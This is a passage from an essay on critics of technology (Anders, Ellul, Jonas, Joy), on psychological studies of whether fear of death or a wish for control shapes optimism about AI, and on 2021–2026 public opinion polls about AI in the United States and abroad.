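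Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan who stole fire for humanity in Greek myth. His first example is a 1942 diary entry about visiting an exhibition of new machines in California with a friend, T. When one of the machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy to be seen beside it. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made. Engineers design a machine for a purpose and can replace any part of it, or the whole machine, with an identical copy. According to Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, people who feel this shame want to be repairable and replaceable too.

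Anders argued that most people take no pride in machines because other people built them, and most of us simply find them in the shops. In a passage that Desperado Philosophy quotes, he says that products are therefore more likely to prove a person's insufficiency than their power.

On Anders's account, someone who wants to upload their mind is ashamed of their body and envies machines for their spare parts. But wanting to be repairable doesn't imply shame. A man with a worn-out hip wants an artificial one because it hurts to walk. Anders also thought that women who wear makeup turn themselves into products. Public Discourse's review of the translation objects that a woman may just want to look attractive to someone. Anders's moral argument is more convincing than his psychology. Being born, unique and mortal is a defect only by the standards we use for machines, and we don't have to apply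 them to people.

### The gap between making and imagining

Anders also described a "Promethean gap," which *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) says takes four forms: people can make more than they can imagine, do more than they can feel, know more than their conscience can handle, and build machines that require more than the human body can give. Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb. Engineers can build a weapon that kills millions, but nobody can picture a million deaths or mourn them a million times as much as one.

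Later research supports what he said about feeling. In the early 1990s, economists asked three groups of people what they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Anders wanted people to stretch their imagination through training, much as St Ignatius devised exercises for the soul. Public Discourse finds this too vague, because Anders held that nobody can describe what the training should produce and that the attempt is what matters. Arithmetic may help more. A health minister can't feel 200,000 deaths, but she can calculate that she needs 200,000 doses of a vaccine. That closes part of the gap, though only for people who care enough to act on the answer.

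Dawsey, who writes as a socialist, objects that Anders blames a weakness all humans share and neglects who owns the machines and profits from them. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a working-class one. He was right that a bomb kills both classes, but a few people decide whether to build it, as Anders knew. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) explains his paradox that humanity is both all-powerful and powerless, because some people can destroy the world and most can do nothing about it. With AI, the gap in imagination is most dangerous in the few people who decide which systems to build.

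### Ellul on choices that nobody makes

Jacques Ellul tried to explain how people lose control of technology even when nobody plans it. In *The Technological Society*, he used "technique" to mean any method that people have deliberately made as efficient as possible, with examples ranging from shaving to the Normandy landings.

In Ellul's account, technique becomes autonomous through a series of sensible decisions. People once did a job the way custom suggested, but then began to compare methods by calculation. Once a specialist has shown which method works best, there is little left to choose, because anyone who prefers another looks irrational and falls behind. New methods also cause problems, which people try to solve with further methods. The sociologist Robert Merton emphasised in his foreword to the 1964 English edition of Ellul's book that no one intends the result.

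Kurzweil could accept most of Ellul's account, since he also thinks technology will keep advancing whatever any one person does. But optimists who believe in automatic progress think each advance gives people more of what they want, so people would have chosen this future anyway. Greater efficiency doesn't always have that effect, since a call centre can halve the length of its calls without helping more callers. Ellul thought people learn to want whatever each advance gives them, and so are losing the ability to choose.

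Ellul's claim is hard to test, because he can treat unhappiness in a technological society as confirmation and say that people who seem happy have merely given in. It also relies on a vague idea of efficiency. A hospital can be organized to treat as many patients as possible or to lose as few as possible, and somebody has to decide which. Groups can also refuse efficient tools. Many Amish communities allow a telephone in a shared hut but not in the home, because they think having one at home would weaken family life. However, the Amish don't have to defend themselves against a rival army, and Ellul's argument is much stronger where people compete.

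In *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, Hanks and Hanks separate Ellul's claim that technology is autonomous from his claim that it determines how people live. The second claim is less convincing, because France and Germany made opposite choices about nuclear power. Similarly, a country could keep AI out of its courtrooms even if nobody could stop companies from improving it.

In his foreword to the English edition, Ellul made his forecast conditional on people giving up their responsibilities and never considering resistance. So although he can sound like a fatalist, he was giving a warning. It rests on the judgement that a comfortable life isn't enough if people no longer choose its purposes.

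### Jonas and the priority of the bad forecast

Hans Jonas, whom Thesis Eleven's *Utopia Inverted* (2019) describes as Anders's lifelong friend, turned a similar fear into a rule for decisions. Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, argued that bad forecasts should prevail over good ones. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Modern technology has effects so large and so distant that nobody can forecast them reliably.
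2. People may gamble with their own lives, but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity.
3. Humanity can do without a great improvement, but it cannot recover from extinction.
4. So when an action might end humanity, people should act on the bad forecast, even if the good one seems more likely.

Jonas wanted people to use fear to discover what they value, since they often notice what matters only when they imagine losing it. He also wanted to protect more than survival. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Guillaume, 2019) quotes his demand that our actions be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". A future in which machines kept people as contented pets would presumably not meet that demand. But a transhumanist could disagree about what counts as genuine, and the demand itself cannot settle the disagreement.

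The second premise needs a reason why humanity must continue. Jonas argued that living things have purposes, that it is good for purposes to exist, and that humans, as the beings in whom nature has developed furthest, have a duty to preserve them. Bertrand Guillaume thinks Jonas never quite established this by reason alone. A successionist might use the same argument to say that AI could develop purpose further. Jonas could reply that an organism has purposes because it must constantly renew itself or die, which an ordinary computer doesn't have to do. But anyone who simply wants humanity to continue can accept the rule without his theory of life.

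### Does the rule forbid too much?

Andreessen's complaint that delay kills people applies to Jonas too. In 2000, researchers announced golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. Children died of vitamin A deficiency in the meantime, though technical problems caused part of the delay. Jonas can answer that his rule doesn't apply to golden rice, which could not plausibly end humanity.

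The answer doesn't work when a technology might both save many lives and end them all. According to Bertrand Guillaume, Jonas thought the possibility of the worst outcome was enough to forbid a technology. Guillaume contrasts this with the precautionary principle in law, under which governments take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more. Suppose a vaccine would save a million people but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction. Even if extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the expected loss would be only about one life. Jonas's rule would still forbid the vaccine, which can't be right. A sound rule must take probability into account, as calculations of acceptable risk do.

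The rule of always preferring the bad forecast also seems to forbid every large innovation, because someone with enough imagination can connect almost anything to the end of the world. The printing press, for example, spread the knowledge that led to nuclear weapons. But refusing to innovate might also be fatal, if it left people unable to stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. Both choices then have a bad forecast, and the rule provides no way to choose between them.

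The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed making this kind of caution more reasonable by limiting it to cases where the threat is realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond what they can secure anyway. Superintelligence arguably meets the first three conditions. The fourth is much more doubtful, since someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what AI might add. Jonas's conclusion is therefore most persuasive when people can get most of the benefits without taking the risk, or can wait for them.

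Jonas feared that democracies might not accept the sacrifices his rule required, and he considered whether a well-meaning tyranny would be needed. But a government with the power to stop every dangerous technology could threaten the genuine human life he wanted to protect.

### Joy's case for giving technologies up

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was an unlikely critic of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that in a hotel bar in 1998, Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled him most turned out to be a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's.

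Kaczynski, who admired Ellul, argued that people would let machines make more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually society would become too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". He thought this would happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but rightly thought his argument deserved an answer, since Kaczynski's murders don't make his reasoning about computers wrong.

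When Joy told the computer designer Danny Hillis about his fears, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. But people can get used to things that are bad for them, and Kaczynski expected them to. Hillis had also said that he was as fond of his body as anyone but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200, which sounds like a love of life rather than Promethean shame.

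Joy worried most about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves and spread, as an engineered germ could. He also thought that small groups would be able to use these technologies without large facilities or rare materials. He thought it quite likely that within 20 years people would have "assemblers", tiny machines that build things atom by atom, but nobody has built one. His expectation that computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI by 2030 looks much more plausible now than it did in 2000.

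Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the transhumanist site Extropy.org, called this unrealistic. Joy's favourite precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by an international ban in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy recognised that compliance would be hard to check, particularly for technologies with commercial uses. Checking may be easier than he expected for advanced AI in one respect, because training the most capable systems has taken enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

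Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Under Jonas's rule, they would have had to wait until they could rule the danger out. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that would mean about 7,000 deaths on average, even without counting future generations. Germany had already surrendered, so the physicists could no longer justify the risk as a way to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first. Waiting would have done harm too, because the war in Asia was still killing thousands of people every week. Edward Teller, whose calculation had started the worry, later dismissed the danger entirely.

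Joy wrote that whether people would survive their technologies was "not yet decided", and he asked them to weigh the hope of near immortality against a greater risk of extinction.

### Warnings meant to fail as predictions

Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." He thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well. This is fair, but it also gives alarmists an easy excuse, since they can always say that the warning worked if the disaster doesn't happen.

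We can often check whether a warning helped prevent harm. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers would misread the new date, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, but countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. The alarm was probably exaggerated, though many of the repairs were necessary. A good warning about AI should explain how the harm would happen and what would prevent it, so that people can check whether anyone took those steps and whether the danger fell as a result.

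In *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (2019), an essay translated long after his death, Anders warned against the opposite mistake of treating "not yet" as "never". He complained that people saw each year without nuclear war as proof that they had learnt to live with the bomb. Survival is still some evidence about the risk, though. If the risk of nuclear war had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would have been about one in 4,600. At 1% a year, it would have been 45%. So 80 years without nuclear war is strong evidence against a very high annual risk but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1%, which is still frightening.

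Anders also told people to frighten their neighbours as themselves, according to The Brooklyn Rail. Jonas thought people ought to fear for future generations. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (Ferguson, 2025) argues that Jonas meant more than that such fear would be fitting, useful or virtuous. Fear can be useful without being fitting. If a 5% risk leaves people unmoved, a campaigner may be tempted to call it 50%. The exaggeration might save lives once, but people who find out will have less reason to believe the next warning.

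A warning can also help cause what it was meant to prevent. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American work that led to the bomb, and Germany never came close to building one. Fear that someone else will build a dangerous AI first can likewise lead people to build it themselves.

### Does "superhuman" make humans smaller?

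The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks some warnings about AI do harm by calling it "superhuman", a word enthusiasts also use. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that calling a machine superhuman because it solves problems faster implies that solving problems is all there is to being human. People who accept this may value their own judgement less and forget about empathy, moral intelligence and conscious experience. At a 2023 conference, she asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers to warn of losing control to AI, how a system without these things could be more than human.

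Vallor's argument doesn't mean that AI is less dangerous, and she agrees that unpredictable systems need much better control. A virus has no empathy or self-reflection and can still kill millions of people. Bengio's warning requires only that an AI be better than people at the things that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and research, so he could give the same warning without the word "superhuman".

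It is less clear that the word "superhuman" changes how people see themselves. Computers have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s, yet people play more chess than ever and still admire the champions. But chess players decide for themselves what they enjoy about the game. A nurse whose employer measures her only by how fast she updates records may well start to see herself as a slow computer, which is very close to what Anders thought he saw in T. Researchers could test Vallor's prediction by asking whether people trust their own judgement less after reading about "superhuman" AI than after reading the same facts in plainer words.

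Her value judgement doesn't depend on the result. But it would be risky to defend human worth only by pointing to what machines lack. Vallor describes AI tools as "dark inside", but that defence would weaken if a later machine turned out to be conscious. A father's love for his daughter doesn't depend on her being better than everyone else at something, so he would have no reason to replace her with a machine that could do everything she does.

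## Do fear of death and the wish for control drive these attitudes?

Günther Anders thought that people who envy machines are ashamed of their bodies. Critics of optimism about AI more often say that optimists are afraid to die, or can't bear having so little control over their lives. Researchers can test these claims. If fear of death drives optimism, forecasters should tend to expect the AI breakthrough that could save them to come shortly before they would otherwise die. A reminder of death should make people more hopeful about technology, and those who fear death most should be the keenest on mind uploading.

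### Do forecasters expect to be saved just in time?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. Kelly wrote in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* that most of the favourable predictions about future technology give dates within the predictor's own lifetime.

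Kelly's version is too easy to satisfy. A 25-year-old can expect to live about 55 more years, so any forecast shorter than that fits the law, whatever she feels about death. Only about half of the Singularity predictions Kelly gathered fell within the predictor's lifetime, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100. Maes's original observation is a better test, because wishful thinking is the only obvious reason for the dates to cluster near the end of each predictor's life.

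Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked whether predictions of human-level AI cluster around the predictor's expected death. In a database of predictions going back to 1950, they could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions of human-level AI. Only 12 of these (22%) put its arrival within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it, about nine would have fallen in that range, so 12 is weak evidence of a pattern.

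AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second check on a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were about 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so the correlation between age and predicted wait would be close to −1. The actual correlation was almost zero, at −0.017.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, with 34 of 95 predictions putting AI 16 to 25 years away. This can look like the Maes–Garreau law if we notice only the older predictors. A 60-year-old who says "20 years" seems to be hoping that AI will save him from death, but a 30-year-old colleague may give the same answer. One explanation is that a date 20 years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant, with little risk that she'll be proved wrong during her career. The paper also concluded that experts' predictions looked just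 like other people's, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The test of the Maes–Garreau law doesn't depend on that comparison.

Ray Kurzweil fits Maes's description well, since he expects human-level AI in 2029, the year he turns 81. But he is one of the most famous forecasters in the field, and we can infer little about the others from a single famous case.

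AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for uploading, which would save people from death more directly than human-level AI. Maes's claim was about uploading, and nobody seems to have tested it on a proper sample. However, the people she had in mind expected superhuman AI to make uploading possible almost at once, so wishful thinking should have affected their predicted dates for AI too.

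Recent changes in forecasts are also hard to explain by the forecasters' lifespans. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that AI researchers moved most of their estimates earlier between surveys in 2022 and 2023, when they were only a year older. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks) later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. News about AI is a more likely reason for these changes than a new fear of death.

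### Does losing control make people believe in progress?

According to compensatory control theory, people who feel little control over their own lives look for reassurance that something else is in control, such as God or the government. The psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens and his colleagues thought that belief in progress might give the same reassurance to people who aren't religious, because it implies that humanity will eventually have things under control.

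*Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) describes four studies that the group published in 2010. In the first two, participants read an essay whose author argued that progress is an illusion, then rated that author, so a lower rating suggests a stronger wish to defend progress.

| Participants | Why one group felt less control | Measure | Less control | More control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 people | Recalled an event they couldn't control | Rating of the essay's author (1–9) | 4.42 | 5.63 |
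| 155 people, about half of whom read this essay | Gave reasons why the future is uncontrollable | Rating of the essay's author (1–9) | 4.06 | 5.01 |
| 43 students | Were on a plane instead of on campus | Belief in progress (1–7) | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| 43 people | Did both of the first two tasks | Rise of a line they drew for technology up to 2100 | 17.8 mm | 14.1 mm |

All four results go in the direction the theory predicts. The differences range from about 0.7 to 1 standard deviation (a measure of how much people in a group vary), which is large for psychology. In the second study, feeling less in control did not simply make people harsher critics. Some participants read an essay attacking the Dutch railways instead, and feeling less in control didn't make them rate its author much lower.

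The plane study is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to fly. Passengers may be on their way to a holiday, and they are sitting in an impressive piece of technology, both of which could affect their attitudes. Rutjens found that feelings of control statistically accounted for part of the difference, but a study of 43 people can't rule out other explanations.

Small samples are a problem for all these studies. The first study had about 18 people in each group, so a difference of less than about 0.7 standard deviations would not have been statistically significant. Journals tend to publish significant results, so small published studies often exaggerate an effect or report one that doesn't exist.

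This may have happened with an experiment that helped inspire Rutjens's work. In 2008 Aaron Kay and colleagues reported that people who had recalled a loss of control believed more strongly in a controlling God, but they had only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands and found no effect (*Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, 2019). Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more in a controlling God, but the study found no such link among the Dutch participants.

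Nobody seems to have repeated the progress experiments on that scale. Even if the results hold up, they are about progress in general and not about AI. Someone who feels powerless might welcome a machine that takes charge, or might see it as one more thing she can't control.

### Does a reminder of death make people more hopeful?

According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they will die partly by holding on to a culture or set of beliefs that will outlast them. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend those beliefs more strongly. Three experiments in *Things will get better* (Rutjens, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2009) supported this. After thinking about their own death, people disagreed more with an essay that argued against progress. In another experiment, reading the essay made thoughts of death come to mind more easily. Strengthening people's belief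 in progress made a reminder of death less likely to bring up such thoughts.

Rutjens later separated moral progress from technological progress. A representative sample of 276 Dutch adults wrote about either their own death or dental pain, then used a slider from −10 (decline) to +10 (progress) to rate what they expected over the next ten years. Among less religious people, writing about death raised expectations of moral progress by about two points. It had no clear effect on religious people, or on anyone's expectations of technological progress. In *A March to a Better World?*, Rutjens, van Harreveld and colleagues argue that belief in progress gives people a sense of purpose only when it concerns humanity and society, not merely technology. This makes it harder to attribute optimism about AI to fear of death, unless the optimist also expects AI to make society better, as many do.

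The evidence for the theory itself is now in doubt. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. About half the labs designed their own procedure, and the rest followed one that the organisers had developed with advice from some of the original researchers and other experts. Neither set of labs found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

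Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, who co-wrote the 1994 study, objected that the researchers had departed from their own plan. The three thought the plan required at least 40 people per condition at each lab, and they found a significant effect when they left out labs that fell short. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then compared 45 datasets produced by different rules about whom to include. All but two gave evidence against the effect. In those two, the results were only 1.5 and 1.7 times as likely if the effect was real as if it was not. When nearly everyone was included, the results were about ten times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The critics' main analyses kept between 225 and 699 people, too few to settle the question.

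The labs collected data from September 2016 to May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, which could have changed how Americans reacted to essays about their country. At least one original author had said they would not run the study at that time. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two other failed attempts to reproduce the effect, both experiments on patriotism, one with 101 Norwegians and one with 784 Americans.

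*Registered Replication Report*, a study in 22 labs with 3,447 participants, confirmed that these prompts can make people think about death, and that the effect is clearest when researchers measure it straight away. It is doubtful whether such thoughts then lead people to defend their beliefs.

*Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat* (Zarzeczna and Preston, 2025) reports an experiment on whether thinking about death leads people to find more meaning in science. In it, 697 non-religious adults in Britain and the United States wrote about either their own death or dental pain, then rated how far science gave them a sense of meaning and connection. The two groups differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Only 35% of those who wrote about death described feeling anxious about it, and 29% said they weren't afraid. Excluding this 29% made little difference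 to the result. A critic could argue that these people were hiding their fear, even from themselves, but would need another way to measure it.

### Who approves of mind uploading?

The most direct evidence linking fear of death to hopes for machines comes from research on mind uploading. In four studies with 952 participants in all, the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues asked people to judge a fictional scientist who uploads a mind to a computer (*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, 2018). People who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more, as did people who knew more science fiction. People who cared more about moral purity, or who felt sexual disgust more easily, were more likely to condemn it. The link with sexual disgust is surprising because uploading involves no sex, but it may reflect a wider feeling that people shouldn't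 tamper with the body.

In 2021 the group reported that people higher in Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, also approved more of mind uploading. A 2023 study of 1,007 people found less approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife. People who expect to live on after death may feel less need for uploading, which fits the idea that it is a substitute for religion. But they may also think that a computer can't hold a soul. In that case they reject patternism, and their disapproval doesn't show how much they fear death.

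These findings about people's traits are all correlations. Science fiction may make uploading seem more normal, or people who already like the idea may read more of it. Approving of uploading is also different from expecting it to work. Someone who fears death could support the research while being fairly sure it will fail. Many people who are optimistic about AI have no interest in uploading.

### Why a motive leaves the truth open

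Fear of death is probably related to whether people like the idea of mind uploading. There is little evidence that it determines when people expect powerful AI or makes them optimistic about AI in general. The evidence that the wish for control drives these attitudes comes mainly from small experiments that need replication.

Optimists could be right even if better studies showed that they are afraid to die. Sigmund Freud, who thought religion was wishful, called a belief an illusion when a wish was a large part of the reason for holding it, but he added that an illusion need not be false. His example was a girl from an ordinary family who believes that a prince will marry her, as has happened in a few cases. C. S. Lewis made a similar point about a man who believes he has plenty of money in the bank. We have to check the man's sums, not his psychology, to find out whether he does, and it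 is worth asking why he made a mistake only if the sums are wrong.

Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. Suppose you think there is an even chance that AI will soon cure ageing, and an expert tells you it will. If she would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, you should raise your estimate to 75%. If she wants a cure so badly that she would say it 80% of the time when it was false, you should raise it only to 53%. Her wish makes her claim weaker evidence, but it gives you no reason to go below 50%. Her wish also doesn't affect evidence that other people can check, such as the results of a drug trial.

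Fear of death can support opposite views about how soon to build superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's calculations give someone who wants to live a reason to launch it fairly soon, while Olle Häggström wants to slow down because he worries that AI will kill him. If both sides fear death equally, that fear can't explain their disagreement.

People explain pessimism about AI in similar ways, saying that those who warn of disaster are depressed, want to feel important or have replaced one apocalypse with another. Feelings may well have some influence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns about AI, has said that his outlook varies with his mood. In a 2024 study of 298 people, Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues found that those more inclined to believe in conspiracies had more negative attitudes to AI. But the study measured general attitudes, not estimates of the risk of extinction,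 and a suspicious person may be right to suspect a particular company. Even when a warning comes from a gloomy person, it still has to be checked against the evidence.

Supporters of terror management theory have also linked thoughts of death to lost hope. Wisman and Heflick (2015), in *Hopelessly mortal*, predicted that such thoughts would make people with low self-esteem less hopeful about their own lives. A critic could therefore use fear of death to explain either optimism or pessimism. To test the theory properly, psychologists can predict who will gain hope and who will lose it, then measure the changes. Critics who diagnose fear of death from a writer's essay about AI have usually measured neither that fear nor the writer's self-esteem.

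## What the public hopes and fears

Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people what they think of AI. In the United States, far more people are worried about it than enthusiastic, while in most of the other countries that Gallup has surveyed, good feelings about it are more common than bad ones. The difference is partly real and partly a result of how pollsters word their questions.

### Few Americans are enthusiastic

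In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five national surveys, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% did.

In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, for example, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Pew asked 3,488 adults in June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Among Democrats, 56% said they were more concerned than excited, as did 49% of Republicans, so party explains little of the concern.

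Pew Research Center has asked this question since 2021. The figures in the table come from its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by nearly six to one in 2026. Pew's 2021 question defined AI and called it "computer programs", which may account for a little of the change. But almost all the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular. Concern has hardly changed since, although AI has improved greatly and warnings about it have become much more common.

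### What a middle answer does

The six-to-one ratio makes Americans sound more hostile to AI than they are, because it leaves out the 37% who are equally concerned and excited. When a pollster offers no middle answer, these people have to choose. In an online survey that Google paid for and Ipsos (2026) conducted in autumn 2025, 33% of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. Pew's figure at the time was 10%. If the two samples were alike, about six in ten of Pew's middle group would lean towards excitement when they had to choose.

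Google benefits from good news about AI, but independent pollsters have found a similar share. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 53% expected more harm. So perhaps one American in ten is enthusiastic about AI, and about one in three is favourable on balance.

In 2021 the middle and excited groups together made up 63%, so a majority might have chosen excitement if everyone had been forced to pick a side. In 2026 the two groups made up 46%, so concerned people would still have led even if everyone in the middle had sided with the excited group.

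Offering middle options also affects how people answer policy questions. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. But in a Blue Rose Research poll that Teslo (2026) published in November in *Building an unpopular world*, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Many people who would rather slow down would presumably push the button if they had no milder option.

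Other polls also suggest that slowing AI down is the more popular option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

### What it means to be concerned about extinction

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk.

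They probably do, but the question doesn't measure how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might be somewhat concerned, and so might someone who puts it at 50%. Researchers who survey experts often ask for a probability, which would at least separate those two people.

Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. C. S. Lewis's worry about the power that technology gives some people over others seems to be more common than the fear of a machine uprising. Nearly three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People with either fear can support the same remedy, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

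### Is worry about AI Western?

Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and in 34 of them more adults felt positive about AI than negative. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, most expected it to be good for their country (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Negative feelings led in the other three countries, the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

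Gallup's wording makes it easier for people to express hope about AI than Pew's does. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. When asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future, many participants refused to choose. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asked separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry, so people could report several at once.

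Gallup also explained AI by naming familiar tools and uses, such as writing text and answering questions. People who have just heard that description are likely to think of a chatbot that helps them write letters, whereas Quinnipiac's question about survival makes people think of future systems. The same person can consistently like the chatbot and fear those future systems.

Pew Research Center also found more concern than excitement about AI abroad. Across 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally.

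Americans give gloomier answers than other people to the same Gallup questions, so wording can't explain the difference. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that worry was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta, and called it "a uniquely Western phenomenon". Similarly, in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited on average, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

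Diego-Rosell suggested that people who are already anxious may carry that feeling over to AI. This is plausible for Palestinians living through a war, but it is a poor explanation for worry among the Dutch or New Zealanders. Lack of experience doesn't explain the pattern either. Frequent users of AI tend to trust it more and worry less, yet people in several rich countries with many daily users worry a lot. Gallup doesn't know whether using AI makes people calmer or calm people use it more.

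Fears about jobs better explain why concern about AI differs between richer and poorer countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports a separate Pew survey of 37 countries that found concern about AI especially widespread in high-income countries. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in June 2026 and found a growing gap between advanced and emerging economies. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* links the gap to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs, which people in advanced economies feel especially strongly.

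People outside rich Western countries also fear for their jobs. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compared 29 countries and found that worry about jobs was most common in the Philippines, at about 82%, compared with 68% in the United States and 43% in Finland. The Philippines is much poorer than Finland, but many Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs that AI could take over. People in Japan and South Korea, which are both rich, were unusually comfortable with driverless cars and surgery by robots.

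Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in these attitudes, with the rest coming from differences between people in the same country. The gap between Finland and the Philippines can still be large because people within each country disagree so much. The survey teams did their fieldwork at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, so some gaps between countries may be changes over time.

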